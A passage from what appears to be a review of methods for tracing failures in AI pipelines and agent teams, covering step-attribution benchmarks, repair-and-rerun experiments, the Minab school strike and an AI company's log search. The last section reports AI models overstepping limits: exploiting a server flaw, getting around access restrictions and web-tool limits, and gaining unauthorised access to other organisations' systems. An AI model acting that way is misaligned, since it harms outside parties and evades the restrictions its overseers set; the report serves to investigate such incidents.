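Rerunning parts of a failed run helped less. The method selected up to three suspect steps, changed the input at each so that the agent would avoid the suspected mistake, and observed the next three steps. Step accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.3%, which means the faulty step was correctly identified in about seven more of the 220 logs. Because the reruns stop before the task is finished, they test only whether the agent behaves better right after the change.

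Even with the full record, GPT-4o had trouble finding errors that took a long time to show. In Magentic-One's runs, GPT-4o found the labelled step in 52% of cases when the mistake came late, 19% when it came in the middle, and 8% when it came early. An early mistake, such as a poor division of the task, may look reasonable until a search based on it fails many steps later.

### Weak models or an ill-posed question?

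The low scores could mean that models are bad at finding the faulty step, or that many failures have no single faulty step. Agreement among human experts can help distinguish these explanations. If the question were too ambiguous to answer, experts working separately would agree with each other about as rarely as the models agree with them.

Annotators seem to do considerably better than that in TraceElephant. On the assumptions above, two annotators chose the same step about 66% of the time before any discussion, while GPT-4o, given the same kind of record, matched the final label 30% of the time. The model's weakness best explains the gap between 30% and 66%, which current models would probably narrow. Ambiguity or human error best explains the remaining gap between 66% and 100%, which no improvement in the models would close.

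Ma and colleagues' review allows a similar estimate for Who&When's long logs. A perfect investigator who always matched the 15 certain labels would score 52% if it matched none of the 14 uncertain ones, and 76% if it matched half of them. GPT-5's results imply that it matched about 31% overall. Claude Opus 4.8's 39% in the October study is closer to the lower ceiling of 52%, which falls within its margin of error.

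So a score of 39% on long logs is much better than it sounds, but models could still improve a lot. GPT-5 missed nearly half of the labels that the reviewers considered certain, a third of which pointed to an error message, so ambiguity doesn't explain those misses. A better model can't make up for inputs missing from the log. The missing inputs also affect people, who labelled Who&When from the same incomplete logs.

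Disagreement also arises because definitions of the responsible step differ, which better models or logs would not change. A model asked to find where an error began will contradict a label that marks where recovery became impossible. Annotators can settle this by choosing one definition in advance, but they need a repair experiment to tell whether correcting the chosen step would have saved the run.

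### Planted errors are much easier to find

Expert labels are expensive, so some researchers plant errors in successful runs and record the location of each, which gives them thousands of logs where the faulty step is known. Duan and colleagues tested the word-counting method on 6,257 such failures from a collection called Who&When Pro, and it found the planted step 91% of the time. When they retrained the method on labelled logs from TraceElephant and tested it on natural failures from that collection, it found the right step only 27% of the time.

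The planted logs are also shorter, averaging about six steps compared with about 27 for the TraceElephant logs, and there were far fewer natural failures to learn from. But these differences don't explain the whole gap. Qwen2.5-14B, a language model with no special training for the task, scored 62% on the planted errors. On the short natural failures from Who&When, which average about nine steps, it put the labelled step first only 18% of the time.

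Planted errors may leave traces that have little to do with the mistake itself. When Duan and colleagues hid the content words and the task, their method still found 87% of the planted steps. It is hard to judge whether a step is wrong without knowing what it is about, so the method must have relied largely on wording or format. These cues also varied between systems. On agent frameworks absent from its training data, the method found 49% of the planted steps across all the logs, no more than a rule that always picks the last step.

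An impressive score on planted errors is therefore weak evidence that a tool will help with real failures. Specialised tools' scores on natural failures also call for caution. In *StepFinder*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small network and reported that it beats language models at finding the faulty step in Who&When. When Duan and colleagues tested it, it ranked the correct step highest in 17% of the short Who&When logs, barely more than the 16% achieved by always picking the first step. On TraceElephant it scored 11%, against 9% for guessing. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* likewise reports that attempts to rebuild four other specialised methods, none of which had usable public code, did not match the published results.

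### Useful answers short of a single step

An engineer does not always need to find the exact faulty step and can instead classify what went wrong. Cemri and colleagues published one such classification, MAST, in 2025. Ma and colleagues describe it as covering failures in understanding the task, planning, using tools and checking the result. According to In and colleagues, its collection has 1,600 runs, and each label applies to a whole run.

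This avoids some arbitrary choices. For example, the orchestrator and the browsing agent were both at fault in the run with the non-existent control, and an annotator can use MAST's category "inter-agent misalignment" instead of blaming one of them. But an engineer can't tell from the category where to make a change.

Knowing the step can also make it easier to classify the error. In Duan and colleagues' tests on planted errors, a classifier that read only the suspected step correctly identified the agent, step and error type in 77% of runs. A classifier given the same suspected steps and the whole log did so in 69%. The rest of the log probably made classification harder because it also contains the error's later consequences.

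A method can also list several likely steps instead of picking one. On the short Who&When logs, the word-counting method included the labelled step in its top three choices 78% of the time, compared with 35% for three random choices. That was about twice as often as it ranked the step first. An engineer using the list would have three steps to check instead of nine. Using several models can also improve a ranking. On MP-Bench's long logs, combining one answer from each of three different models gave better rankings than combining three answers from the best single model, even when all three models came from OpenAI.

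Verdicts that are unreliable for single runs may still be useful when totaled over many runs. Across Magentic-One's 58 logs, all three of Zhang and colleagues' methods correctly identified the browsing agent as most often at fault. Such totals can help an engineer decide which agent to improve first, provided the mistakes in the verdicts aren't all biased in the same direction. A method that blamed the browsing agent every time would also have identified it correctly, so the engineer should compare a sample of the verdicts with human labels before relying on the totals.

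## Experiments that repair one stage and rerun the chain

To test whether one component caused an error, an engineer can correct its output, rerun the later components and compare the new final result with the original. The perfect-transcript tests of speech systems used this method.

Comparing the original run with the rerun shows how much repairing the stage would help. The comparison is weaker evidence of what caused the failure, because the rerun can succeed for other reasons.

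### Repairing an image-captioning chain by hand

Nushi and colleagues tested a three-model chain for captioning photographs. Its visual detector has a vocabulary of 1,000 words for objects and activities, and gives each word it detects a confidence score. A language model, which does not receive the photograph, uses the detected words to generate the 500 sentences it scores as most likely. A reranker then compares the sentences with the photograph and picks one.

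The researchers ran the chain on 1,000 photographs and paid crowdworkers to rate the captions from 1 to 5. A caption counted as satisfactory if most of its raters gave it a 4 or 5. Crowdworkers also made the repairs:

- For the detector, they removed wrong words from its list and added missing ones.
- For the language model, they marked sentences that were clumsy or described an implausible situation, and the researchers deleted these.
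- For the reranker, they chose the best caption from its top ten.

| Repair | Satisfactory captions | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | – |
| Visual detector | 68.0% | 10.2 |
| Language model | 59.3% | 1.5 |
| Reranker | 73.6% | 15.8 |
| All three | 86.9% | 29.1 |

The system's designers had expected the detector to matter most, so the experiment changed their priorities. It also showed that a detector should favor avoiding wrong words over catching every right one, since removing wrong words raised the share of satisfactory captions to 66.8%, while adding missing ones raised it only to 58.5%.

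The reranker clearly made poor choices. For 46.1% of the photographs, no worker chose the caption it had picked. But the test also favoured repairs to the reranker, because no later component could spoil them. A worker who avoids a caption with a wrong word in it also compensates for the detector's mistake as well as the reranker's.

The language model's small gain of 1.5 points is harder to interpret because the workers could only delete its bad sentences, not write better ones. The gain measures only the value of filtering, and a better language model might have helped much more. For one photograph, the detector correctly listed a horse, but none of the language model's sentences described the unusual scene.

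Repairing everything cost $1,850, including $250 for the ratings. That is cheap compared with building three better models. However, the workers' corrections simulate nearly perfect components, which engineers may not be able to build.

### Entangled components

A photograph with no blender in it received the caption "A blender sitting on top of a cake". The detector had listed "blender" with only 0.57 confidence. The language model then wrote an odd sentence containing the word and ranked it 108th of its 500 captions, but the reranker chose it. Kästner and colleagues use this case to show how hard it is to blame one component when all three performed poorly and none corrected for the others' mistakes.

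To detect such entanglement, an engineer has to repair the components both separately and together. Let p₀ be the success rate with no repair, p(A) and p(B) the rates with one repair, and p(AB) the rate with both. The interaction between the repairs is

p(AB) − p(A) − p(B) + p₀.

In the version of Frau Meyer's call with errors in both recognition and translation, repairing either stage alone doesn't work but repairing both does, so the interaction is 1. If either repair alone had been enough, the interaction would be −1.

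In the captioning chain, the three separate gains add up to 27.5 points and the joint gain is 29.1, so the repairs seem almost independent on average. But they could still interact on many photographs. Photographs that need two repairs raise the joint gain relative to the sum, photographs that either repair would fix lower it, and these effects can cancel out.

A correct repair can also make the result worse. When the workers corrected only the detector's activities, the share of satisfactory captions fell from 57.8% to 57.1%. Correcting only the objects raised it to 69.1%, more than the 68.0% from correcting both.

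A drop of 0.7 points amounts to seven photographs and could easily come from variation in the ratings. The individual cases are better evidence. The language model could not make sensible sentences from some of the correct activities, and produced captions such as "A woman holding an office". Another photograph showed a teddy bear in glasses on a keyboard, for which the detector had wrongly listed "computer". The original caption put the bear on top of a computer, which was nearly right. With the corrected list, the caption included a person who wasn't there, because the language model assigned a low probability to a bear in glasses.

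An engineer who improved activity detection might therefore see slightly worse captions and discard the improvement. Nushi and colleagues conclude that a better detector needs a better language model to go with it.

### A better model that harms the system even after retraining

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) show in *Fixes That Fail* that making one model better at its own task can make a later model worse, even after the later model is retrained on the improved output. They call such an improvement self-defeating.

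Their analysis divides a system's error into parts. Suppose that one model's output is the input of a second model, and consider four levels of error in the final result:

- L*, the error of the best possible system
- L₁, the error with the best conceivable second model, given the first model's output
- L₂, the error with the best second model of the type that the engineers use
- L, the error with the second model that they actually trained

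The amount by which the system falls short of the best possible one is then

L − L* = (L₁ − L*) + (L₂ − L₁) + (L − L₂).

The upstream error, L₁ − L*, arises when the first model's output lacks something the task needs. The approximation error, L₂ − L₁, arises when the second model is too simple to use what it receives. The estimation error, L − L₂, arises when the second model has too few training examples or trains imperfectly.

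Improving the first model can increase any of these errors. An image model may get better at telling cats from dogs by representing all dogs in the same way, which increases the upstream error because it removes the details a later model needs to identify breeds. More accurate output may also form a more complicated pattern that a simple second model can't represent or can't learn from a few examples.

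If two models supply a third, their errors may also have cancelled out. Correcting one of them then leaves the other's errors exposed.

Wu and colleagues tested this on a system that uses a pair of cameras to detect cars and pedestrians. A depth model measures disparity, which is how far a point shifts between the left and right images. Software converts disparity d into depth as C/d, where C is a constant that depends on the cameras, and uses the depths to build a three-dimensional map. Separate detectors then look for cars and pedestrians.

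They trained one version of the depth model to minimise errors in depth and another to minimise errors in disparity. The average disparity error was 1.28 for the first version and 1.21 for the second. They also trained new detectors for each version. The table shows the detectors' average precision, which is higher when a detector finds more of the objects and raises fewer false alarms.

| Detector | Original depth model | Improved depth model | Perfect depth |
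|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.9 | 38.8 | 68.1 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.6 | 32.8 | 55.5 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.4 | 27.6 | 55.2 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.0 | 43.1 | 62.2 |

Three of the four scores fell. The fourth barely changed, but that detector did worse on a second measure, which uses a view from above.

For cars, the likely reason is that the same error in disparity causes a larger error in depth at a distance. If C is 400, a point 10 metres away has a disparity of 40 and a point 40 metres away has a disparity of 10. If each disparity is measured as one too small, the near point is placed at 10.3 metres and the far one at 44.4. The improved model was more accurate within 20 metres but less accurate beyond that, where most of the cars were.

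That can't explain the result for pedestrians, because the test counted only those within 20 metres. But the detectors had also trained on more distant pedestrians, whose shapes the improved depth model made noisier. When Wu and colleagues trained the detectors only on nearby pedestrians, the improved depth model raised Point-RCNN's score from 30.5 to 34.2 and Frustum PointNet's from 44.1 to 46.1. Point-RCNN's new score was still only about the same as its starting score of 34.4.

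The losses for cars are about one point, and Wu and colleagues give no margins of error, so some of that loss may come from variation between training runs. The 6.8-point loss for pedestrians is harder to explain that way.

The last column of the table is in effect a repair experiment. Perfect depth would raise Point-RCNN's score for cars by 28 points, which is a good reason to work on the depth model, but a real improvement to that model made car detection worse. A test with perfect corrections shows how much a perfect component would help, and may not predict the effect of a slightly better one. Nushi and colleagues suggest inserting only some of the workers' corrections to simulate imperfect repairs.

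### Estimating each component's share without repairs

Repairing outputs by hand takes time and requires outputs that people can read. In *SETA*, Chowdhury and D'Souza (2026) propose a statistical method that works without repairs. Software runs the chain on an image and again on a version with added fog, blur or noise, then checks whether each component's output stays consistent. This requires rules about what should stay the same, but not correct answers.

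The system fails a test if any component breaks one of its rules. In the basic version, the failure contribution of component i is

FC(i) = failed tests in which component i broke a rule / all failed tests,

and its share of the failures is

α(i) = FC(i) / ΣFC(j),

where the sum covers all the components. Suppose 100 tests fail, a detector breaks a rule in 80 of them and a classifier in 40. Their contributions are 0.8 and 0.4, so the detector gets two thirds of the failures and the classifier one third.

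Chowdhury and D'Souza applied this to a vision system for railway maintenance vehicles. Its detector finds objects such as signals and signs, and calls specialised classifiers for some of them, including one that reads speed limits. When an image was altered, the detector was not allowed to find new objects or change any labels, and each remaining box had to overlap closely with the original. The classifiers only had to give the same label as before.

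In fog, the detector scored 0.45, the speed-sign classifier 0.30 and the main-signal classifier 0.10. These scores can't be the shares that the formula defines, because shares should add up to 1, and the scores add up to 0.85 in fog, 0.25 for one type of noise and 1.05 for changes in brightness. The ranking may still be informative, since the detector scored highest under all ten kinds of alteration in the results.

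The method makes several assumptions:

- The output for the original image is a suitable reference. A component that makes the same mistake on both images passes.
- The rules cover the changes that matter.
- The alterations resemble the conditions in which the system will work.
- The effects of different alterations are independent of each other.

Chowdhury and D'Souza also acknowledge that the scores show correlation, not causation. If fog makes the detector misplace a sign and the classifier then misreads it, both count as faulty. If the detector misses a sign in the fog, the classifier never runs, but the procedure still counts the missing call as a deviation by the classifier.

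An engineer could separate the two with a repair experiment, by giving the classifier the sign's correct position in the foggy image and running it again. The statistical method is useful for deciding where to try that first.

### Editing the runs of agents

In experiments with agents, a language model usually writes the repairs. DoVer, the method developed by Ma and colleagues, has four stages:

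1. A model divides the log of a failed run into attempts, each of which starts with a new plan.
2. For each attempt, it names a suspected agent and step, and gives a reason.
3. It rewrites either the plan or an instruction from the orchestrator to another agent.
4. Software restores the saved state of the system at that step, inserts the edit and lets the agents continue. It repeats this three times for each edit.

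Ma and colleagues had to generate new failed runs to test it, because the Who&When logs record messages but not the saved states needed to resume a run. The agents used GPT-4o.

| Tasks | Framework | Failed runs | Runs with at least one edit | Edited attempts | Success rate after editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web tasks from AssistantBench | Magentic-One | 26 | 23 | 72 | 17.6% |
| GAIA questions from Who&When | Magentic-One | 26 | 25 | 99 | 17.6% |
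| Other easy GAIA questions | Magentic-One | 26 | 25 | 63 | 27.5% |
| GSMPlus mathematics problems | AG2 | 214 | 141 | 198 | 49.0% |

Ma and colleagues summarise this as recovering 18–28% of failures in one framework and 49% in the other, but these are percentages of edited attempts, not of failed runs. The GAIA runs from Who&When had about four edited attempts each, which gave each run about twelve chances to succeed. The GSMPlus figure also leaves out 73 failed runs for which the model proposed no edit.

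DoVer confirms a suspected error if at least two of the three reruns succeed. It refutes one if the agents usually follow the edit but neither succeed nor make much progress. On the Magentic-One tasks, DoVer confirmed or refuted about 30–60% of the suspected errors. Most of the others were inconclusive, often because the agents hadn't carried out the new instruction.

In one refuted case, the model's hypothesis was that the browsing agent had failed to open a file of railway data. The agent had already opened it, and telling it to open the file again didn't help. In an inconclusive case, the edit told the agent to jump to the bottom of a page, but the agent had no tool for that.

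Engineers then added this tool and improved PDF handling, and DoVer's edits solved three previously inconclusive runs. Ma and colleagues don't report reruns with the new tools but without the edits, so the tools alone may have been enough, or both the tools and the instructions may have had to change.

*CausalFlow* tests every step rather than starting with a suspected one. It allowed three replacements per step and repaired 555 of 1,299 failed single-agent runs (42.7%). The repair rate ranged from 21.9% on difficult web-search questions to 52.4% on school mathematics. The counts for programming problems are inconsistent, because the 523 successes and 488 failures add up to more than the total of 947 problems.

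Many of these repairs did not involve a full rerun. On programming problems, software ran the corrected code against tests. On the other tasks, a language model predicted or graded the result, so 354 of the 555 repairs depend on a model's judgement. The researchers checked samples of the web-search and medical repairs by hand. Of those they could judge, about 9% of the web-search repairs and about 14% of the medical repairs were wrong.

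The model that wrote the replacements also received the correct answer, with an instruction not to use it directly. Without the answer, the success rate of its proposals fell from 62.6% to 41.4% on web-search questions but rose from 54.3% to 60.6% on programming problems. The answer seems to have helped most where no program could check the result. DoVer also gives the correct answer to the model that writes its repairs.

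A simpler method, in which the model criticises and rewrites its whole solution, repaired 80.3% of the programming failures, compared with CausalFlow's 41.2%, but it made larger changes. Someone who only wants working code would prefer the rewrite, but a small edit is more useful for finding the mistake.

### Runs that succeed without a repair

A failed run may succeed when an engineer runs it again, because language models are random. Suppose an engineer resumes a failed run ten times from the same step without changes, and it succeeds twice. With an edit, it succeeds five times in ten.

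Five successes in ten reruns with the edit, against two in ten without it, are weak evidence that the edit helped, although the improvement looks large. If the edit made no difference, distributing the seven successes at random among the twenty reruns would produce a split at least this uneven about 35% of the time (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.35). The edit may well have worked, but ten reruns of each kind are too few to tell. With 30 of each and the same success rates, p would be about 0.03.

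DoVer's rule for confirming a suspicion is also fairly easy to satisfy by chance. If an unedited rerun succeeds with probability q, an edit that does nothing will succeed in at least two of three reruns with probability

3q²(1 − q) + q³.

This is 10% if q is 0.2 and 35% if q is 0.4.

Trying many edits makes chance successes more likely. If a useless edit succeeds 5% of the time, and a method tries three edits on each of ten steps, the chance that at least one of the 30 edits succeeds is 79%. Neither DoVer nor CausalFlow reports unedited reruns from the same steps, so their results don't show how many of the successes came from the repairs.

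Ma and colleagues compared DoVer with two methods that had a model criticise the final answer, and neither method rescued any of the 26 failed GAIA runs. But those methods either rewrote the answer or gave the agents one extra round, while DoVer resumed the runs from many earlier points, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of DoVer's edits from the effect of its extra attempts.

*MASIF* (2026) provides the missing control for seven combinations of agent team and task. The researchers restored each run to the state before a step labelled as faulty. They then either let it continue unchanged or replaced the step with a correction. The effect of the repair is the difference between the two rescue rates:

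ΔRR = RR(repaired) − RR(unedited).

Repairs clearly helped in four of the seven combinations. On GSMPlus, with the same type of mathematics team as in DoVer's test, unedited reruns rescued 42.1% of failed runs, and repairs brought no clear additional benefit. The models may have differed, so subtracting 42.1 from DoVer's 49.0 would not reliably measure what its repairs added. Still, much of DoVer's best result could have come from rerunning alone.

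Failed runs sometimes succeed when replayed without repairs, and the rate at which this happens varies a lot. *ReplayRCA* (2026) measures this rate first to exclude failures that don't recur reliably. In one group of tasks, only three failures had seemed systematic, and these succeeded in 60%, 80% and 80% of unedited replays. That left no failures in the group on which to test repairs.

*Repair or Resample?* (2026) tested whole-task restarts on 536 failed runs from three agent frameworks and found that feedback about the earlier failure gave no advantage over an unguided restart with the same budget. In one case, the two methods with feedback answered that the percentage couldn't be determined. The unguided restart gave the accepted answer of 30% and counted as a repair, although the agents still hadn't done the research and the output attributed the figure to general historical patterns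 instead of the required evidence.

Repaired runs can usefully be compared with more than unedited reruns. *InT* (2026), which studies reasoning by single models, compares continuing from a corrected step with continuing from the wrong step and with continuing from just before it, where the model can choose again. The corrections did better than both alternatives, so their benefit went beyond removing the mistake and giving the model another chance.

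An inserted message can also help an agent just by interrupting it. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), a study of agents for security tasks, therefore includes a placebo. Some runs receive a message with relevant help, and matching runs receive one with the same number of bytes and lines but no useful guidance. Both runs in a pair start from the same random seed for the environment.

The study analyzes the pairs with McNemar's test, which uses only those in which one run succeeds and the other fails. Suppose there are nine such pairs, and the run with the helpful message succeeds in eight of them. If the messages were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time.

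Using the same random events in both versions also makes comparisons more precise. *MAGMA-GEN* (Bernat, Grard and colleagues, 2026) does this for simulated robots, where a sound decision can fail because an object slips from the robot's grip. It restores the simulator to an earlier moment, tries alternative actions under the same random disturbances, and compares how often the robot then completes that stage of the task. This prevents an action from appearing better just because the object happened not to slip.

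| Study | What the researchers changed | Comparison without the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Nushi and colleagues | One or more components' outputs | The original captions |
| Ma and colleagues (DoVer) | A plan or instruction | No unedited reruns reported |
| *CausalFlow* | One step | No unedited reruns reported |
| *MASIF* | A step labelled as faulty | Unedited reruns from the same state |
| *ReplayRCA* | Repairs based on a model's diagnosis | Unedited replays |
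| *Repair or Resample?* | Feedback before a full restart | Restarts without feedback |
| *InT* | One reasoning step | Continuing from the error, and choosing again |
| *Beyond End-to-End Success* | An added message | No message, and a placebo message |

The original captions are a reasonable control for Nushi and colleagues' experiment. Their chain picks the highest-scoring sentence, so it should produce the same caption whenever it receives the same photograph.

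### Why a successful repair may not reveal the cause

Even if an edit reliably turns failure into success, the edited step may not be where the failure began. In the telephone example, telling the booking agent to check the time with the caller would have saved the booking, although the error was in the translation. DoVer's new plans can also work this way, when the agents avoid an obstacle instead of correcting the mistake that created it.

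The repair may also add information that the original component never had, especially if the model writing it is given the correct answer or is stronger than the original. A model given the right answer can make almost any run succeed by editing the last message in the chain, whatever went wrong earlier. In *MASIF*, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the corrections, while a smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B, had generated many of the runs, so some of the benefit may have come from having a better model do part of the work.

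A fairer test of a component would limit the correction to outputs the component could have produced from its own input. Shah's method, in which the same model chooses again, comes close.

A failed repair does not show that a step was harmless, because another error may still be spoiling the result or later agents may have ignored the correction. Three failed reruns are also weak evidence that a repair doesn't work, since a repair that works 30% of the time will fail in all three about a third of the time.

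*Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI* (2026) looks for every minimal set of repairs, meaning one that saves the run and in which every repair is needed. For Frau Meyer's original call, correcting the translation is enough by itself, and so is having the booking agent ask its question, so each forms its own set. In the entangled version, correcting both the transcript and the translation forms one set, though a question from the booking agent might still be enough by itself. An engineer gets a list of ways to prevent the failure, with none singled out as the cause.

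The number of reruns needed for a complete search grows quickly with the length of the run. A run of 30 steps has 30 possible single repairs and 435 possible pairs. Testing each of these 30 times would take 13,950 reruns, even with only one candidate correction per step. An engineer can avoid most of those reruns by using a log-based method to choose a few suspect steps and testing repairs only on those.

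The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) finds that attribution methods usually infer responsibility from recorded runs without testing whether a change would alter the result. A proper test requires a system that engineers can restore to an earlier state. Adding this function to AG2 took Ma and colleagues about a thousand lines of code and a few days of one engineer's work. Restoring an earlier state may be impossible outside a test environment, because an agent may have sent a payment, or a website it used may have changed.

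## Failures in systems in use, and the records left to investigate them

Engineers can rarely rerun a failure that happened in ordinary use, so they depend on whatever records the system kept. Little published evidence comes from such failures, and most labelled agent logs come from researchers' own tests.

### Where failures begin in workflows built on commercial platforms

*Diagnosing Failure Root Causes in Platform-Orchestrated Agentic Systems* (Ma, Xie and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a survey of working systems. It covers 307 failed runs from ten workflows, five each on Dify and Coze, two platforms where users build chains of agents by connecting boxes on a screen. The workflows wrote and repaired code, planned trips, answered product questions and produced research reports.

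The workflows were realistic, but users had publicly shared only 14 of the failed runs. The researchers produced the other 293 by running 1,387 test inputs, so the mix of failures depends on the inputs they chose. Program repair, for example, accounts for a fifth of the failures because 62 of its 100 inputs failed, compared with 21 of 163 for code generation.

Three experts labelled the cause of each failure, using a scheme of 16 causes at three levels. Seven causes concern a single agent, seven concern the workflow that connects the agents, and two concern the platform. The experts' agreement before discussion was high (Cohen's kappa of 0.85). People may agree more easily on the kind of fault than on the exact step.

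Most failures began within a single agent. The two most common causes, with more than 50 cases each, were badly designed prompts and limits in the model's knowledge or reasoning. In the workflows, the main problems were missing checks on inputs and unreasonable dependencies between steps. These dependencies were more common on Coze, which Ma, Xie and colleagues attribute to two very long serial workflows. Platform faults, such as an unavailable service, were less common.

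These results are of little help in deciding who should be held responsible for the failures. A badly designed prompt counts as an agent-level cause, but its writer is usually the person who built the workflow rather than the maker of the model.

The researchers checked the more common labels with repair experiments. Repairs that matched the label fixed 90.1% of runs with a wrongly formatted response and 96.3% of those with a language or encoding fault. Repairs meant for other causes worked less often. Those repairs also gave the system another chance to succeed, so luck alone can't explain the difference. Some mismatched repairs worked, which suggests that the causes overlap.

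In another experiment, the researchers inserted one fault at a time and recorded whether the run stopped or finished with a poor result.

| Inserted fault | Run stopped | Run finished with a poor result |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable service | 88.1% | 3.2% |
| Wrongly formatted response | 78.3% | 11.2% |
| Missing check on inputs | 51.2% | 21.8% |
| Badly designed prompt | 5.3% | 84.8% |
| Limited knowledge or reasoning | 2.1% | 72.5% |

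About 21% of the test inputs failed without an inserted fault, so the rates may include some runs that would have failed anyway, but the contrast is still large. The two most common causes rarely stop a run, so an operator who counts only error messages would miss most of the failures from these causes and overestimate the share due to platforms and formats.

Language models were poor at naming the cause from the log. The best of six models named the right cause 13.0% of the time without the list of causes and 33.6% with it. Always choosing the most common cause would have been right more than 16% of the time, if accuracy means choosing the right category. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better.

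### The strike on a school in Minab

In some chains, people and software pass information to each other, and a failure can be fatal. The Associated Press (2026) reported that at least one American missile hit a primary school in the town of Minab on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

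Press reports, most of them based on unnamed officials or people who know about the Pentagon's inquiry, place faults at several points:

- The Defense Intelligence Agency passed the building to Central Command, the headquarters running the war, with a label marking it as a military target. The New York Times (2026) reported this in March. A fence had separated the school from a military base since some time between 2013 and 2016, and satellite images showed a sports field and walls painted blue and pink.
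- An analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but others missed the analyst's note, and some military computer systems did not exchange data. The Decoder attributes this account to the Los Angeles Times.
- Officials ignored repeated warnings in the Pentagon's target-development platform to check old intelligence again. Three sources told CNN this, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).
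- Staff relied too heavily on AI, and the Pentagon had cut staff. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, takes this from a Bloomberg investigation.

The AI system was Palantir's Maven, which combines data from many sources and helps commanders make decisions. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior officials said the Pentagon used Maven in the campaign to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. According to The Decoder, Maven included Anthropic's model Claude. EconoTimes cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school site.

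David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that AI helped with targeting but that he believes a human made the final decision, according to EconoTimes. Even if he is right, that person may have relied on a mistaken recommendation.

These accounts could all be true. Maven might have recommended the school because it received an outdated label, and staff might have ignored a warning to check that label. Maven's fault would then depend on whether it was supposed to check for outdated labels. If correcting the label would have kept the school off the target list, the label was probably the earliest decisive error. The earliest inevitable step would come later, perhaps at the final approval.

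Several of the reports also draw on the same unpublished inquiry, so they may repeat one set of findings instead of confirming each other. Their headlines can also reduce several causes to one. Erfan's headline blames AI, but the article also lists flawed intelligence, outdated images and staffing cuts. The headline of the French article *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine* traces the strike to Palantir's AI, but the article's summary of the same Bloomberg report says only that excessive use of Maven contributed.

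Official findings could settle some of this, but the Pentagon has not released them. An independent investigation began in March (The Jerusalem Post, *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). On 19 May the head of Central Command said the full investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). On 23 October the inquiry was still unpublished and AI's role was still unresolved, according to EconoTimes.

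The UN mission found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes. The finding concerns who is accountable and does not identify which component failed.

Investigators with full access could test each explanation against particular records.

| Explanation | Records needed | Finding that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The label was wrong when Central Command received it | The agency's entry for the site, with dates and changes | The entry, as sent, marks the school as military |
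| The analyst's note never reached the people choosing targets | The note, and logs of what each system passed on | One system has the note and the next never received it |
| Staff ignored warnings | Warnings shown for this target, and the responses | Someone dismissed a warning about this site |
| Maven made an error of its own | Its full input and output for this target | It received evidence of a school and recommended the site anyway |
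| Claude contributed | Maven's requests to Claude, and the replies | A reply added or omitted something that changed the recommendation |
| Reviewers relied too heavily on AI | What they saw, how long they spent, and how often they rejected other targets | They approved nearly everything without an independent check |

If Palantir or the military saved Maven's state, investigators could also correct the label and see whether Maven still recommended the school. They could then restore the label and remove Claude's replies.

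Totals for the whole campaign can't replace these records. According to The Decoder, the system suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, or one every 86 seconds. Without knowing how many people reviewed them, nobody can tell from that figure how long anyone spent on the school.

### How Anthropic searched its own logs

AI companies have an advantage over outside investigators because they keep detailed transcripts of their models' work, but they can still take months to find an incident. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of unintended action:

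- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
- using link-shortening services to get around the limits of a web-reading tool.

Some cases involved US government websites. Anthropic says the real-world impact was minimal, and it notified the agencies. It did not name the organisations, and gave less detail than usual to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. That is a sensible precaution, but it makes the account harder for outsiders to check.

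An earlier report, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), describes such a search in more detail. The company first used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and disclosed them on 30 July.

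The search had missed some transcripts of tests with internet access because the company's list of those tests was incomplete. Staff found them in August, while collecting transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The overlooked transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. If the company had deleted logs after 90 days, it could not have found the incident this way.

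Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including the logs of subagents (agents that work for another agent). A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

Finding four known incidents is a weak test of such a search. If a search detects each incident with probability r, it finds all four with probability r⁴. Even if r is only 0.47, r⁴ is about 5%, so the result doesn't rule out that the search misses half of all incidents. The test is weaker still if the researchers had the known cases in mind when they designed the search.

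A transcript may also leave out information an investigator needs to interpret it. In the four incidents, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. By contrast, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately allowed internet access in a test of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took actions beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs. An investigator would need a record of the test's instructions and network settings as well as the model's actions to tell these situations apart.

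Anthropic also used saved transcripts to test whether Claude had attacked real systems in the earlier incidents because it thought they were simulated. Researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real and had Claude Mythos 5 continue from there. The model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions, so believing the systems were simulated cannot fully explain the behavior, at least for that transcript. Anthropic published the transcript so that others could examine it.

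Each of these incidents involved a single Claude instance and one company's logs. A similar investigation of a chain of models might need records from several suppliers, each with its own rules about what to keep.

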